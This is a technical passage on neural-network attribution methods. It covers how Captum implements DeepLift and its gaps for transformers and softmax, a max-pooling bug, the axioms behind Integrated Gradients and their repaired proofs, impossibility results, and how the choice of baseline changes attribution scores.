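Guided backpropagation times input failed two of these tests. It gave TAL1 patterns positive scores for the GATA1 question, and its scores for the "both" question were no higher when both patterns were present. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the "both" question, even in sequences that contained both patterns. RevealCancel corrected this mistake, which is the same kind as in the min example, where both features are necessary but one receives all the attribution.

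On the DNA task, however, using RevealCancel in every layer made the scores noisy. The best combination used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons act as pattern detectors, so the input to a detector that stays off is mostly noise. RevealCancel worked better in every layer on MNIST but only in the fully connected layer on DNA, and these results don't show how to choose between the rules in advance. RevealCancel also split credit among repeated patterns, so a TAL1 pattern scored lower when the sequence contained more copies of it.

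According to Captum's *DeepLift*, the class supports only the Rescale rule, and RevealCancel is planned for a later release. The best version in each of the two 2017 tests used RevealCancel in at least one layer, so neither version is available in Captum.

### How Captum computes the scores

Captum follows the modified-gradient formulation. Captum's source code for the class carries out these steps:

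1. Join the inputs and their baselines into one batch, so that 16 images become a batch of 32.
2. Run the model once, while hooks (functions that PyTorch calls when a module runs) store the input and output of every supported activation module.
3. Run the backward pass. At each stored activation, replace the usual gradient with the gradient from above times Δy/Δz, or keep the usual gradient if Δz is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰.
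4. Multiply the result by the difference between input and baseline.

Operations without a special rule keep their ordinary gradient. This is correct for linear layers, convolutions and sums, because their gradient equals their multiplier.

```python
from captum.attr import DeepLift

dl = DeepLift(g)
scores, delta = dl.attribute(
    tensor([[3., 1.]]), baselines=tensor([[0., 0.]]),
    target=0, return_convergence_delta=True)
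```

For the example network, this returns the scores (2, −1) and a delta of 0. Creating the object with `multiply_by_inputs=False` returns the multipliers (2/3, −1) instead. The class documentation describes the scores as comparable in quality to those from Integrated Gradients and recommends DeepLift for large datasets because it is much faster. DeepLift needs one pass over a doubled batch, while Integrated Gradients uses 50 steps by default.

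A large convergence delta in DeepLift usually means that the model contains a nonlinear operation for which Captum has no rule. Unlike Integrated Gradients, DeepLift doesn't approximate an integral, so a large delta can't come from using too few steps.

### Which operations have a rule

As with guided backpropagation, the hooks miss function calls such as `torch.relu`. Captum's FAQ therefore states that DeepLift does not work properly with functional nonlinearities. If the example network used function calls, a version of Captum with this limitation would apply ordinary gradients throughout and return (3, −1), the same as input times gradient, with a delta of 1.

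The current source code no longer has this limitation for common operations. During the forward pass it intercepts certain function calls and attaches a DeepLift rule to each:

| Operation | Rule in the current source |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus, as modules or function calls | Rescale |
| `exp`, squaring, `rsqrt` (one over the square root) and `clamp` | Rescale |
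| Product, quotient, minimum or maximum of two tensors that both depend on the input | Average over both orders |
| Matrix product of two such tensors | Average over both orders |
| Max-pooling, and the maximum along a dimension | Whole change goes to the winning position |
| Softmax as a module | Each probability's change goes to its own logit |
| Softmax as a function call | Split into a shift, `exp`, a sum and a quotient, so a change can also reach other logits |
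| Layer normalisation, SiLU and fused attention | None, so ordinary gradient |

The FAQ is still right about older installations. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes up to version 0.8.0, from March 2025, doesn't mention the functional rules, and the published source page has no version number that would tie them to 0.9.0. A user can check an installed copy directly:

```python
from captum.attr._core import deep_lift
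print(hasattr(deep_lift, "_DeepLiftTensorOpMode"))
```

If this prints `False`, the model should use activation modules.

The rule for two varying tensors averages each one's effect before and after the other has changed. For a product that goes from 1 · 1 to 2 · 3, the change is 5. The first factor adds 1 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, so it gets 2, and the second factor gets the remaining 3.

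Because of the new rules, Captum can also give different scores to the same function written in two ways. At (3, 1), it gives `torch.minimum(i1, i2)` scores of (0.5, 0.5), the same as RevealCancel, but still gives the equivalent i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2) scores of (0, 1).

Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to divide the change in a max-pooling output among its inputs. Suppose a window contains 5 and 2 on the input and 1 and 3 on the baseline. The maximum rises from 3 to 5, and Captum assigns all of that rise to the first position, which holds the 5. When the maximum falls, Captum assigns the change to the position of the baseline's maximum. The scores always add up to the change in the maximum under this rule, but every other position gets nothing, even if its value was almost as large.

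### Transformers and reused modules

Captum has a Rescale rule for GELU, the activation function in many transformers, both as a module and as a function call. Layer normalisation is a bigger problem because Captum treats it as linear. Layer normalisation of two numbers subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, which turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). A small change to either number leaves this result almost unchanged, so the gradients are almost zero. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first output rises from 0 to 1, but both inputs score about 0 and the convergence delta is about −1.

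A model can avoid this if its code implements the normalisation with operations that have rules. The version in Llama models, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, needs only squaring, a mean, `rsqrt` and multiplication. But these models also use the SiLU activation, which has no rule.

How DeepLift handles attention depends on how the model's code computes it. If the code uses separate matrix products and a softmax, DeepLift applies a rule to each step. If it makes a single call to PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention`, Captum uses the ordinary gradient for the whole operation, and the scores need not add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU layers have a similar problem, because Captum can't reach the sigmoid and tanh functions inside them. The class documentation suggests building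 these layers from separate modules instead.

DeepLift handles softmax poorly, even though it has rules for it. Suppose two logits are both 0 on the baseline and are 0 and 2 on the input, and the target is the probability of the first class. That probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12 because the second logit rose. The rule for softmax modules assigns the fall to the first logit, but that logit did not change, so its multiplier is multiplied by zero and its score is 0. The second logit also scores 0, so the scores account for none of the −0.38 change. Calling softmax as a function gives the same scores here, because Captum first subtracts the largest logit from both, which cancels the second logit's rise. If the first logit had risen by 0.001 instead, the scores would add up to the change in probability, but its multiplier would be about −380. Features that pushed that logit strongly in opposite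 directions would then get enormous scores of opposite sign.

A 2020 bug report, which Lightrun reposted, suggests how large such errors can be. A user applied DeepLift to a 12-layer BERT model with softmax modules and got a convergence delta of 1,294,020. Normalising the softmax contributions differently reduced it to −8.5, and the user suspected that each layer magnified the error. Captum's current softmax code has no normalising step. Given the remaining gaps, transformer users should treat DeepLift scores as unreliable until they have checked the delta.

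Targeting logits is an easy way to avoid softmax at the output. Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend it because saturation at the output can distort the scores. For example, a sigmoid output might have the logit x1 + x2 and a baseline of zeros. At (50, 0), the output is very close to 1, so x1 scores 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is still about 1, so x1 scores only 0.25, although it adds twice as much to the logit.

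Reusing an activation module causes an error instead of wrong scores. Captum stores only one input and output for each activation module and deletes them after using them in the backward pass. If the model calls the same `nn.ReLU` twice, the second deletion fails because the values are already gone, and Captum stops with a message to use the module only once. ResNet code often reuses a ReLU this way. Creating a separate module for each use fixes the error. In a version with the functional rules, separate calls to `torch.relu` also work because each call stores its own values.

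A model that moves the batch out of the first dimension, as some sequence models do, can cause errors that are harder to notice. Captum separates the inputs from the baselines by cutting each tensor in half along the first dimension. For the functional rules, it checks only that this dimension has an even length. If the first dimension holds a sequence of 100 words instead of the batch, Captum would subtract the last 50 words from the first 50, rather than the baseline from the input.

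### The max-pooling bug and silent failures

Captum's own code has also caused errors. Version 0.6.0, released in December 2022, attached DeepLift's hooks to tensors instead of modules, which let it handle ReLUs that overwrite their input to save memory. GitHub issue 1276 describes a bug this change caused in max pooling. Each rule used to receive the gradient in a one-element tuple and unpack it by taking element 0. After the change, the gradient arrived as a plain tensor, but the max-pooling code still took element 0, which is the gradient for only the first example in the batch.

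The current source uses the whole gradient and raises an error if its shape doesn't match the input. The release notes for versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 don't list a fix, so anyone using an older version on a model with max-pooling should check whether the `maxpool` function in `deep_lift.py` passes `grad_input[0]` to `torch.where`. If it does, the bug is still there.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how easily a missing rule can go unnoticed. Tangermeme is a Python library for analysing models of DNA, and its version of DeepLift is based on Captum's, according to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*. The comparison used `DeepLiftShap`, which averages DeepLift scores over several baselines, with 20 shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines. The model, BPNet, predicts how strongly the protein GATA2 binds to a sequence of 2,114 letters and where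 along the sequence it binds.

For the total amount of binding, Captum and tangermeme gave identical scores, with convergence deltas around 10⁻⁷. The test for the predicted positions used a custom layer that multiplied each logit by its softmax probability. Neither library had a rule for this layer, and the deltas rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. Tangermeme printed a warning, while Captum returned the same faulty scores without one. Registering the custom layer as a nonlinearity reduced the deltas to almost zero in both libraries.

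The faulty scores were dangerous mainly because they still looked plausible. When the sequence contained a weakened version of the GATA2 pattern, the scores clearly highlighted it. The highlight disappeared once the layer was registered, and the model's prediction had no clear peak there either. A user who saw only the faulty scores would have concluded that the model had detected the pattern.

This comparison used a version of Captum without the functional rules. The current source does have a rule for the product of two varying tensors, so it would treat that particular layer differently. For other activation functions, such as SiLU, a user can still add a rule by hand:

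```python
from captum.attr._core import deep_lift
deep_lift.SUPPORTED_NON_LINEAR[nn.SiLU] = deep_lift.nonlinear
```

This works for modules that apply a function to each number separately. The output must have the same shape as the input, so a layer that also adds up its results has to be split in two.

Captum computes the delta only if the user asks for it, and a custom attribution function can make it misleading. In the first part of tangermeme's comparison, Captum reported deltas between −3.8 and −2.3 for correct scores because it calculated them after applying a DNA-specific correction. Without the correction, the deltas were close to zero. Rounding also produces nonzero deltas, but they are usually much smaller than the misleading ones. On a graphics card, rounding errors reached about 10⁻⁴, and switching to double precision reduced them to about 10⁻¹⁶. As a rule of thumb, the tangermeme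 guide attributes deltas regularly above 0.01 to a missing rule and deltas below 0.001 to rounding.

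## Which axioms each method satisfies and what they prove

The methods give different scores on the example network: (3, −1) for input times gradient, (2, −1) for DeepLift and (1.5, −0.5) for Integrated Gradients. Completeness rules out only (3, −1). Sundararajan and colleagues looked for further requirements because they doubted that experiments could settle such disagreements. A score that looks wrong may be due to the method, the model, or test inputs unlike anything in the training data. They started from axioms, which are properties that a method should have for every network and every input.

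### The axioms and the methods

Besides completeness, the usual list has five axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Despite the name, this is a condition on contributions, not on slopes.
- Dummy: a feature that has no effect on the function gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a network that outputs a·F + b·G are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G.
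- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

In the table, "yes" means the property holds for every network of linear layers and ReLUs, wherever the gradients the method needs exist.

| Method | Sensitivity | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
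|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input times gradient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epsilon rule, with a share for the bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided backpropagation and deconvolution | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLift, Rescale rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
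| Removing one feature at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gradients fail sensitivity because of saturation. Captum's `Saliency` takes absolute values by default, which also breaks linearity. The input x gets a score of 1 for each of the functions x and −x, but a score of 0 for their sum, which is always 0. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail the dummy axiom on a network as simple as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Its output is always 0, but both methods block the negative signal and give a positive x a score of 1.

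Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, point out that this needs one more condition, because a complete method could still attribute the whole change in output to a feature that equals its baseline value. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift avoid this because they multiply by each feature's difference from the baseline.

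### One function, two networks

The objection to DeepLift uses a second network,

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)).

The example network f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU, whereas g subtracts it before. Their intermediate values differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0, so f and g compute the same function.

DeepLift scores f and g differently. In f, the input to the last ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at (3, 1), and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. Both features' signals pass through this ReLU, so their scores are 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 · 1/2 = −0.5. In g, the subtraction happens inside x1's neuron, so it reduces only x1's score, from 3 to 2.

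| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLift, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Epsilon rule without the bias | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Epsilon rule, with a share for the bias | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Input times gradient | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite changes. But their example formula describes a chain of single quantities, where the intermediate changes cancel and the ratios multiply correctly. The problem arises only when a neuron combines at least two features.

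The same pair of networks shows that DeepLift fails the dummy axiom. The network f − g always outputs 0, but because DeepLift is linear, its scores at (3, 1) are (1.5 − 2, −0.5 + 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). These sum to 0, so the convergence delta is also 0 and doesn't reveal the failure. DeepLift also fails symmetry. The network x1 + x2 + f(3·x1, x2) − g(3·x1, x2) computes x1 + x2, but at (1, 1) DeepLift gives the two features 0.5 and 1.5.

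Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but whether it holds depends on the LRP rule. They cite Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, whose epsilon rule divides by the sum of the weighted inputs without the bias. The objection holds for that rule, and its scores for f and g match DeepLift's. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the sum, which makes the rule equal to input times gradient in any ReLU network. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also derives this equivalence. Since gradients don't depend on the implementation, this version of LRP gives f and g the same scores.

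Sundararajan and colleagues worry that a network with spare parameters could end training in either of two equivalent states, with different attribution scores in each. But they built f and g by hand, and their paper doesn't measure how much scores differ between equivalent trained networks, so it doesn't show how often the problem matters in practice. Some ways of rewriting a network leave every DeepLift score unchanged, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, or doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU while halving the weights coming out.

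### Should the wiring matter?

One defense of DeepLift is that an explanation may properly depend on how a network computes its output. Implementation invariance is natural if attribution is defined as a function of F, the input and the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues adopt that definition but note that a wider one could include the implementation.

The networks f and g behave differently internally. If the first hidden neuron's value falls by 10%, the output of f drops from 1 to 0.7, while the output of g drops to 0.8. An engineer who wants to prune neurons or repair a faulty part needs an explanation of the particular network, not just of the function it computes.

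This is a good argument for studying a network's mechanism, but a weaker defence of the Rescale rule. A useful account of f − g would show two parts that cancel. DeepLift's input scores don't show those parts, and they give x1 a negative score even though the output never changed. The objection still applies to questions about the function, such as whether a loan model uses an applicant's postcode.

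### When the methods coincide

Captum's project page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, applies Integrated Gradients and DeepLift to its first example, a toy network with three features. Both methods give the scores (−0.5922, −1.5497, −1.0067). According to the page, DeepLift gives similar scores in less time, but the scores match here because of how the toy network is designed.

The first layer has no bias and the baseline is zero, so no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the input, and Integrated Gradients equals input times gradient. DeepLift gives the same result because every ReLU's input is 0 at the baseline, which makes its multiplier equal to its derivative.

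The input is about (0.2961, 0.5166, 0.2517). Only the third hidden neuron is active, its weights are 2, 3 and 4, and the target subtracts its value. The gradient is therefore (−2, −3, −4), and multiplying it by the input gives the printed scores, apart from rounding. The output layer has a bias of 1, but it raises the output equally at the input and the baseline.

Even in this small network, removing the first feature by setting it to zero gives a score of −0.09 instead of −0.59, because the removal switches on the second hidden neuron, which offsets most of the change. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLift is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, since both methods do the same arithmetic on a network like this.

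| Network and baseline | Methods with equal scores |
|---|---|
| Linear model, baseline of zeros | Input times gradient, epsilon rule with a share for the bias, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, removal, Shapley values |
| ReLU network with any biases | Input times gradient, epsilon rule with a share for the bias |
| ReLU network without biases before its ReLUs, baseline of zeros | Input times gradient, epsilon rule with a share for the bias, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients |
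| One layer of activation functions, any baseline | DeepLift, Integrated Gradients |

Ancona and colleagues proved a related limit on input times gradient, the epsilon rule, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and single-feature removal. For each of these methods, the scores in every group of features add up to the effect of removing the whole group only if the model behaves linearly, because one score per feature can't represent interactions between features. They found a nearly linear case in a shallow network that classified film reviews. Each word contributed almost independently of the others, and all the methods agreed.

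### The uniqueness argument for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the axioms lead to Integrated Gradients in particular. Their argument has four premises:

1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. Only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy all four.
3. An attribution method should also satisfy symmetry.
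4. The straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also satisfy the axioms. They object to Shapley values mainly on practical grounds. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many to try every order, and images with only some pixels switched from the baseline may not resemble the training data. They are less firm on the merits, calling the choice of method "somewhat subjective" for min(x1, x2), where only Shapley values credit both features.

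Premise 2 comes from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on sharing the cost of a project. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall and its attribution scores can be negative. Without those assumptions, methods that integrate gradients along paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

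Suppose F = x1 · x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). One path raises x1 to 2, then raises x2 to 1, then lowers x1 to 1. The first step adds nothing to x1's score because x2 is still 0. The second gives x2 a score of 2, and the third gives x1 a score of −1. The scores (−1, 2) correctly sum to 1, but x1's score is negative even though raising x1 never lowers the output along the path. No average of paths that move steadily towards the input could produce this. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two later uniqueness proofs. They left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least an average of paths of some kind.

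Premise 4 fails for a different reason, which Lerma and Lucas identified in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021). The symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal starting values and equal ending values. These features must stay equal along the whole path, but other features can follow a curve. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the same fact to show that its curved paths preserve symmetry.

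For instance, let each feature cover a fraction t^(1+d) of its change by time t, where d is the size of that change. Two features with the same baseline and the same actual value move together, so this path preserves symmetry. In the example network, x1 follows 3t⁴ and x2 follows t². The output starts to rise later than on the straight line, and the scores are about (1.23, −0.23) instead of (1.5, −0.5). Lerma and Lucas saw no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest choice.

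### The repaired proofs

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired premise 2 by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values, no feature may get a negative score. This excludes the path that doubled back and, together with completeness, linearity and dummy, leaves only averages of paths that move steadily towards the input. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks where almost every path in the average avoids running along a kink.

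That still allows Shapley values and curved paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four ways to exclude the alternatives and leave only Integrated Gradients.

The first covers only methods that use a single path, and it requires affine scale invariance as well as symmetry. Affine scale invariance means that a temperature's score must stay the same when the temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, which rules out the curve above because its shape depends on the units.

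The other three also exclude Shapley values. One requires proportionality, meaning that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) at (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the proportional scores (0.75, 0.25), while Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). The proof also uses linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

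Another characterization replaces proportionality with symmetric monotonicity, which compares features across models. If one feature's slope in one model is never larger than another feature's slope in a second model, its score per unit of change from the baseline can't be larger either. For smooth functions, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, dummy and linearity. Extending the result to ReLU networks requires either a version of symmetric monotonicity stated without derivatives or non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom.

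The last result starts from products of powers. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 at (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients splits the output 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values split it equally. If a method splits every such product in proportion to its exponents, and its scores for polynomial approximations of a smooth function approach its scores for the function itself, the method must be Integrated Gradients.

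These proofs are sound, but people can still disagree about the axioms they add. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors who pool money than for the inputs of a machine-learning model. They also think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

None of the axioms requires similar inputs to get similar scores. For max(x1, x2) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). If the two features are exactly equal, the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients is undefined. Lerma and Lucas therefore restated the completeness theorem to require that the function have a gradient almost everywhere along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the scores can't change this abruptly if the model's gradient changes gradually,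 but the gradients of ReLU networks don't.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods don't generally show how changing a feature would affect the model's output. For example, if income gets a positive score in a loan model, a higher income wouldn't necessarily raise the applicant's chance of approval. The results cover Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. A method is "linear" in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

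Three functions of one feature are enough to see the problem, at the input x = 2 with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at 1 for all three functions, even though raising x slightly increases the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Functions that behave identically near an input can also get different scores. Near x = 2, the constant function 1 is equal to 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but its score is 0 instead of 1.

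The general theorem treats the user as running a test. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Let p be the test's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave in the first way, and q the same for the second. Then for every complete and linear method,

p + q ≤ 1.

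A coin toss already achieves p + q = 1. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. A black image or an all-zero row usually does.
- The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

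Like the table, the proof keeps the function's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away until the output at the baseline produces any desired score. The formal statement does not cover DeepLift, because DeepLift's scores depend on the implementation, but the three functions above are counterexamples for it too.

The plain gradient passes this test if the neighbourhood is small enough, since it measures how the output responds to a tiny change. Over larger steps, it can fail too. Bilodeau and colleagues also discuss an earlier proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that completeness conflicts with a purely local description. Near (3, 1), the example network has gradient (1, −1) at every point, but its output varies, so scores that satisfy completeness must vary too.

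### Replies to the impossibility result

The theorem describes the worst case, and a user may know more about the model than the theorem assumes. If the model is linear, a complete score reveals the direction of the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They took functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, a complete score and the slope at x = 1 had different signs in at least a quarter of cases.

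They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the image results are weaker evidence about scores for whole regions.

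Another reply is that complete scores measure something different. Integrated Gradients divides up the change in output from the baseline to the input, and that change is 1 in all three one-feature functions. On this reading, which fits Ancona and colleagues' distinction between global and local scores, the theorem's criticism applies to a common use of the scores, not to their definition. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this misuse, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome.

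Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about nearby inputs by running the model on those inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, n random trials detect such an effect with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials give more than a 90% chance of detection. The test produces no false positives. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and a similar guarantee for ten features takes roughly 20,000.

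## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

The scores from Integrated Gradients and DeepLift add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so they explain a prediction only relative to that baseline. Changing the baseline changes the scores for the same prediction, and this can happen even when the model's output is the same for both baselines.

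### Four baselines for the example network

In each row, the input is (3, 1), where the example network outputs 1.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change to explain | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (3, 0) | 2 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

When the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the line to the input consists of the points (1 + 2t, t), where h1 = 2t and h2 = t. The last ReLU receives 2t − t = t, which is positive for every t > 0, so the gradient is (1, −1) along the whole line. Integrated Gradients gives 2 · 1 = 2 for x1 and 1 · (−1) = −1 for x2. The score of x2 has doubled, although its own baseline value is still 0, because the new line leaves out the part of the old one where x2 had no effect.

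DeepLift's scores stay the same because the multiplier of the first hidden ReLU rises from 2/3 to 1 while x1's distance from its baseline falls from 3 to 2, so their product is still 2.

With the baseline (3, 0), the change in output is negative, and all of it goes to x2. The scores in each row are correct for that row's baseline. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues more generally that users may choose any baseline, whatever the model outputs there, as long as they read the scores as explaining the difference from that output. Its example is an object detector that outputs the coordinates of a box, for which a black image doesn't give a neutral output.

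Some baselines still give less useful comparisons than others. The straight path from an all-zeros baseline may start far from anything in the training data, and Sarpong and Commey point out that training did not constrain the gradients there.

### Features that match the baseline

Integrated Gradients and DeepLift both multiply by the feature's difference from its baseline value, so a feature that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this on a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the attribution map. With a white baseline, white pixels score zero instead.

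Another example is a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar a score of 0. The explanation then leaves out the main reason the model predicts danger.

This behaviour is intended when the baseline value means that nothing is there, as with the black background of a handwritten digit. It becomes a problem when the same value also carries information.

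### Baselines for images

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. The table adds the mean, which other researchers use.

| Baseline | What it leaves out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or any single colour | Everything except that colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low |
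| Uniform random noise | All structure | Some pixels match by chance, which leaves speckles |
| Input plus Gaussian noise | Some detail, depending on the noise | With little noise, it still shows the object |
| Farthest valid value for each pixel | Nothing reliably | It contains the object's outline |
| Mean of the training images | What distinguishes this image from the average | The average image may resemble no real image |
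| Random training images | What distinguishes this image from others | It needs many samples |

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues erased the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and recorded how quickly the score of the true class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they erased pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on whether the test removes information in the same way as the baseline. When they instead erased a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores.

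A newer measurement suggests that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran plain Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. They used a measure called DiffID, which is the result of adding pixels in order of their attribution scores minus the result of removing them in the same order. Higher is better, and a black baseline scored 0.156, a mean-colour baseline 0.272 and a blurred one 0.304.

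Captum's default baseline is zero. Under the usual ImageNet normalisation, which subtracts the average colour, zero is a mid-grey and black is about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the red, green and blue channels. Users who want a black baseline have to normalise a black image and pass it in.

### Baselines for text, DNA and other data

For text, the common baselines are an all-zero embedding and a row of padding tokens, which are normally used to extend short texts to the length of the longest one in a batch. The two can be identical, because if the model's code declares a padding token in PyTorch's embedding layer, that token's embedding starts at zero and training doesn't change it. In other models the padding token has its own embedding, but the model normally ignores padding, so a text made only of padding may be as unlike the training data as zeros are. Users often keep the start and end markers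 in the baseline, and these score zero because they match the markers in the input.

DNA models have no natural zero either, because every position must hold one of four letters. Neither four zeros nor the average letter frequencies represent a letter. The tangermeme guide uses 20 shuffled copies of the original sequence as baselines. The shuffling destroys binding patterns but keeps the sequence's general composition, including how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. The scores then measure what the order of the letters adds to the model's output.

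If a shuffle leaves a letter in place, that letter scores zero against that copy, which is one reason to use 20 copies. If the letter changes, say from C in the shuffled copy to A in the sequence, two of the four numbers change. The score for A should then be the multiplier for A minus the multiplier for C, since having an A there means not having a C. Captum doesn't make this correction by itself, but `DeepLiftShap` accepts a custom function that does.

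*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used Captum to explain how a model detects depression from brain recordings. It compared a silent baseline with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data but none of its patterns over time.

Climate and weather researchers often use the mean state as a baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked, but warns that in high dimensions the mean state may never occur. For example, if the wind always blows from the east or the west, its mean can be zero even though the air is never still.

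For tumour slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches sampled from slides without tumours as the baseline. It avoids zeros because they can have an unintended meaning in the model's embedding space, and the dataset mean because it tends to favour the more common class. With this baseline, the scores show what distinguishes a slide from a healthy one, which is what a pathologist would want to know.

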